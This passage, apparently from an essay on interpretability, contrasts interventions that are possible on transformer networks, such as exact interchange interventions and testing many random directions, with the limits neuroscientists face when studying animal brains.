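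Other methods require full access to the network. For an exact interchange intervention, a neuroscientist would have to record every relevant neuron while an animal looked at one picture, then impose the same activity while it looked at another. The animal's attention and hunger will also have changed between the two. Neuroscientists also can't test 101 random directions on the same 250 trials in an animal, or block the influence of one item in a sequence while leaving every other connection intact.

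Neuroscientists would face the problem that Sutter's proof raises even if they could record and control every neuron. They would have to decide which translations from neurons to variables to allow, and the restrictions that suit transformers may not suit brains.
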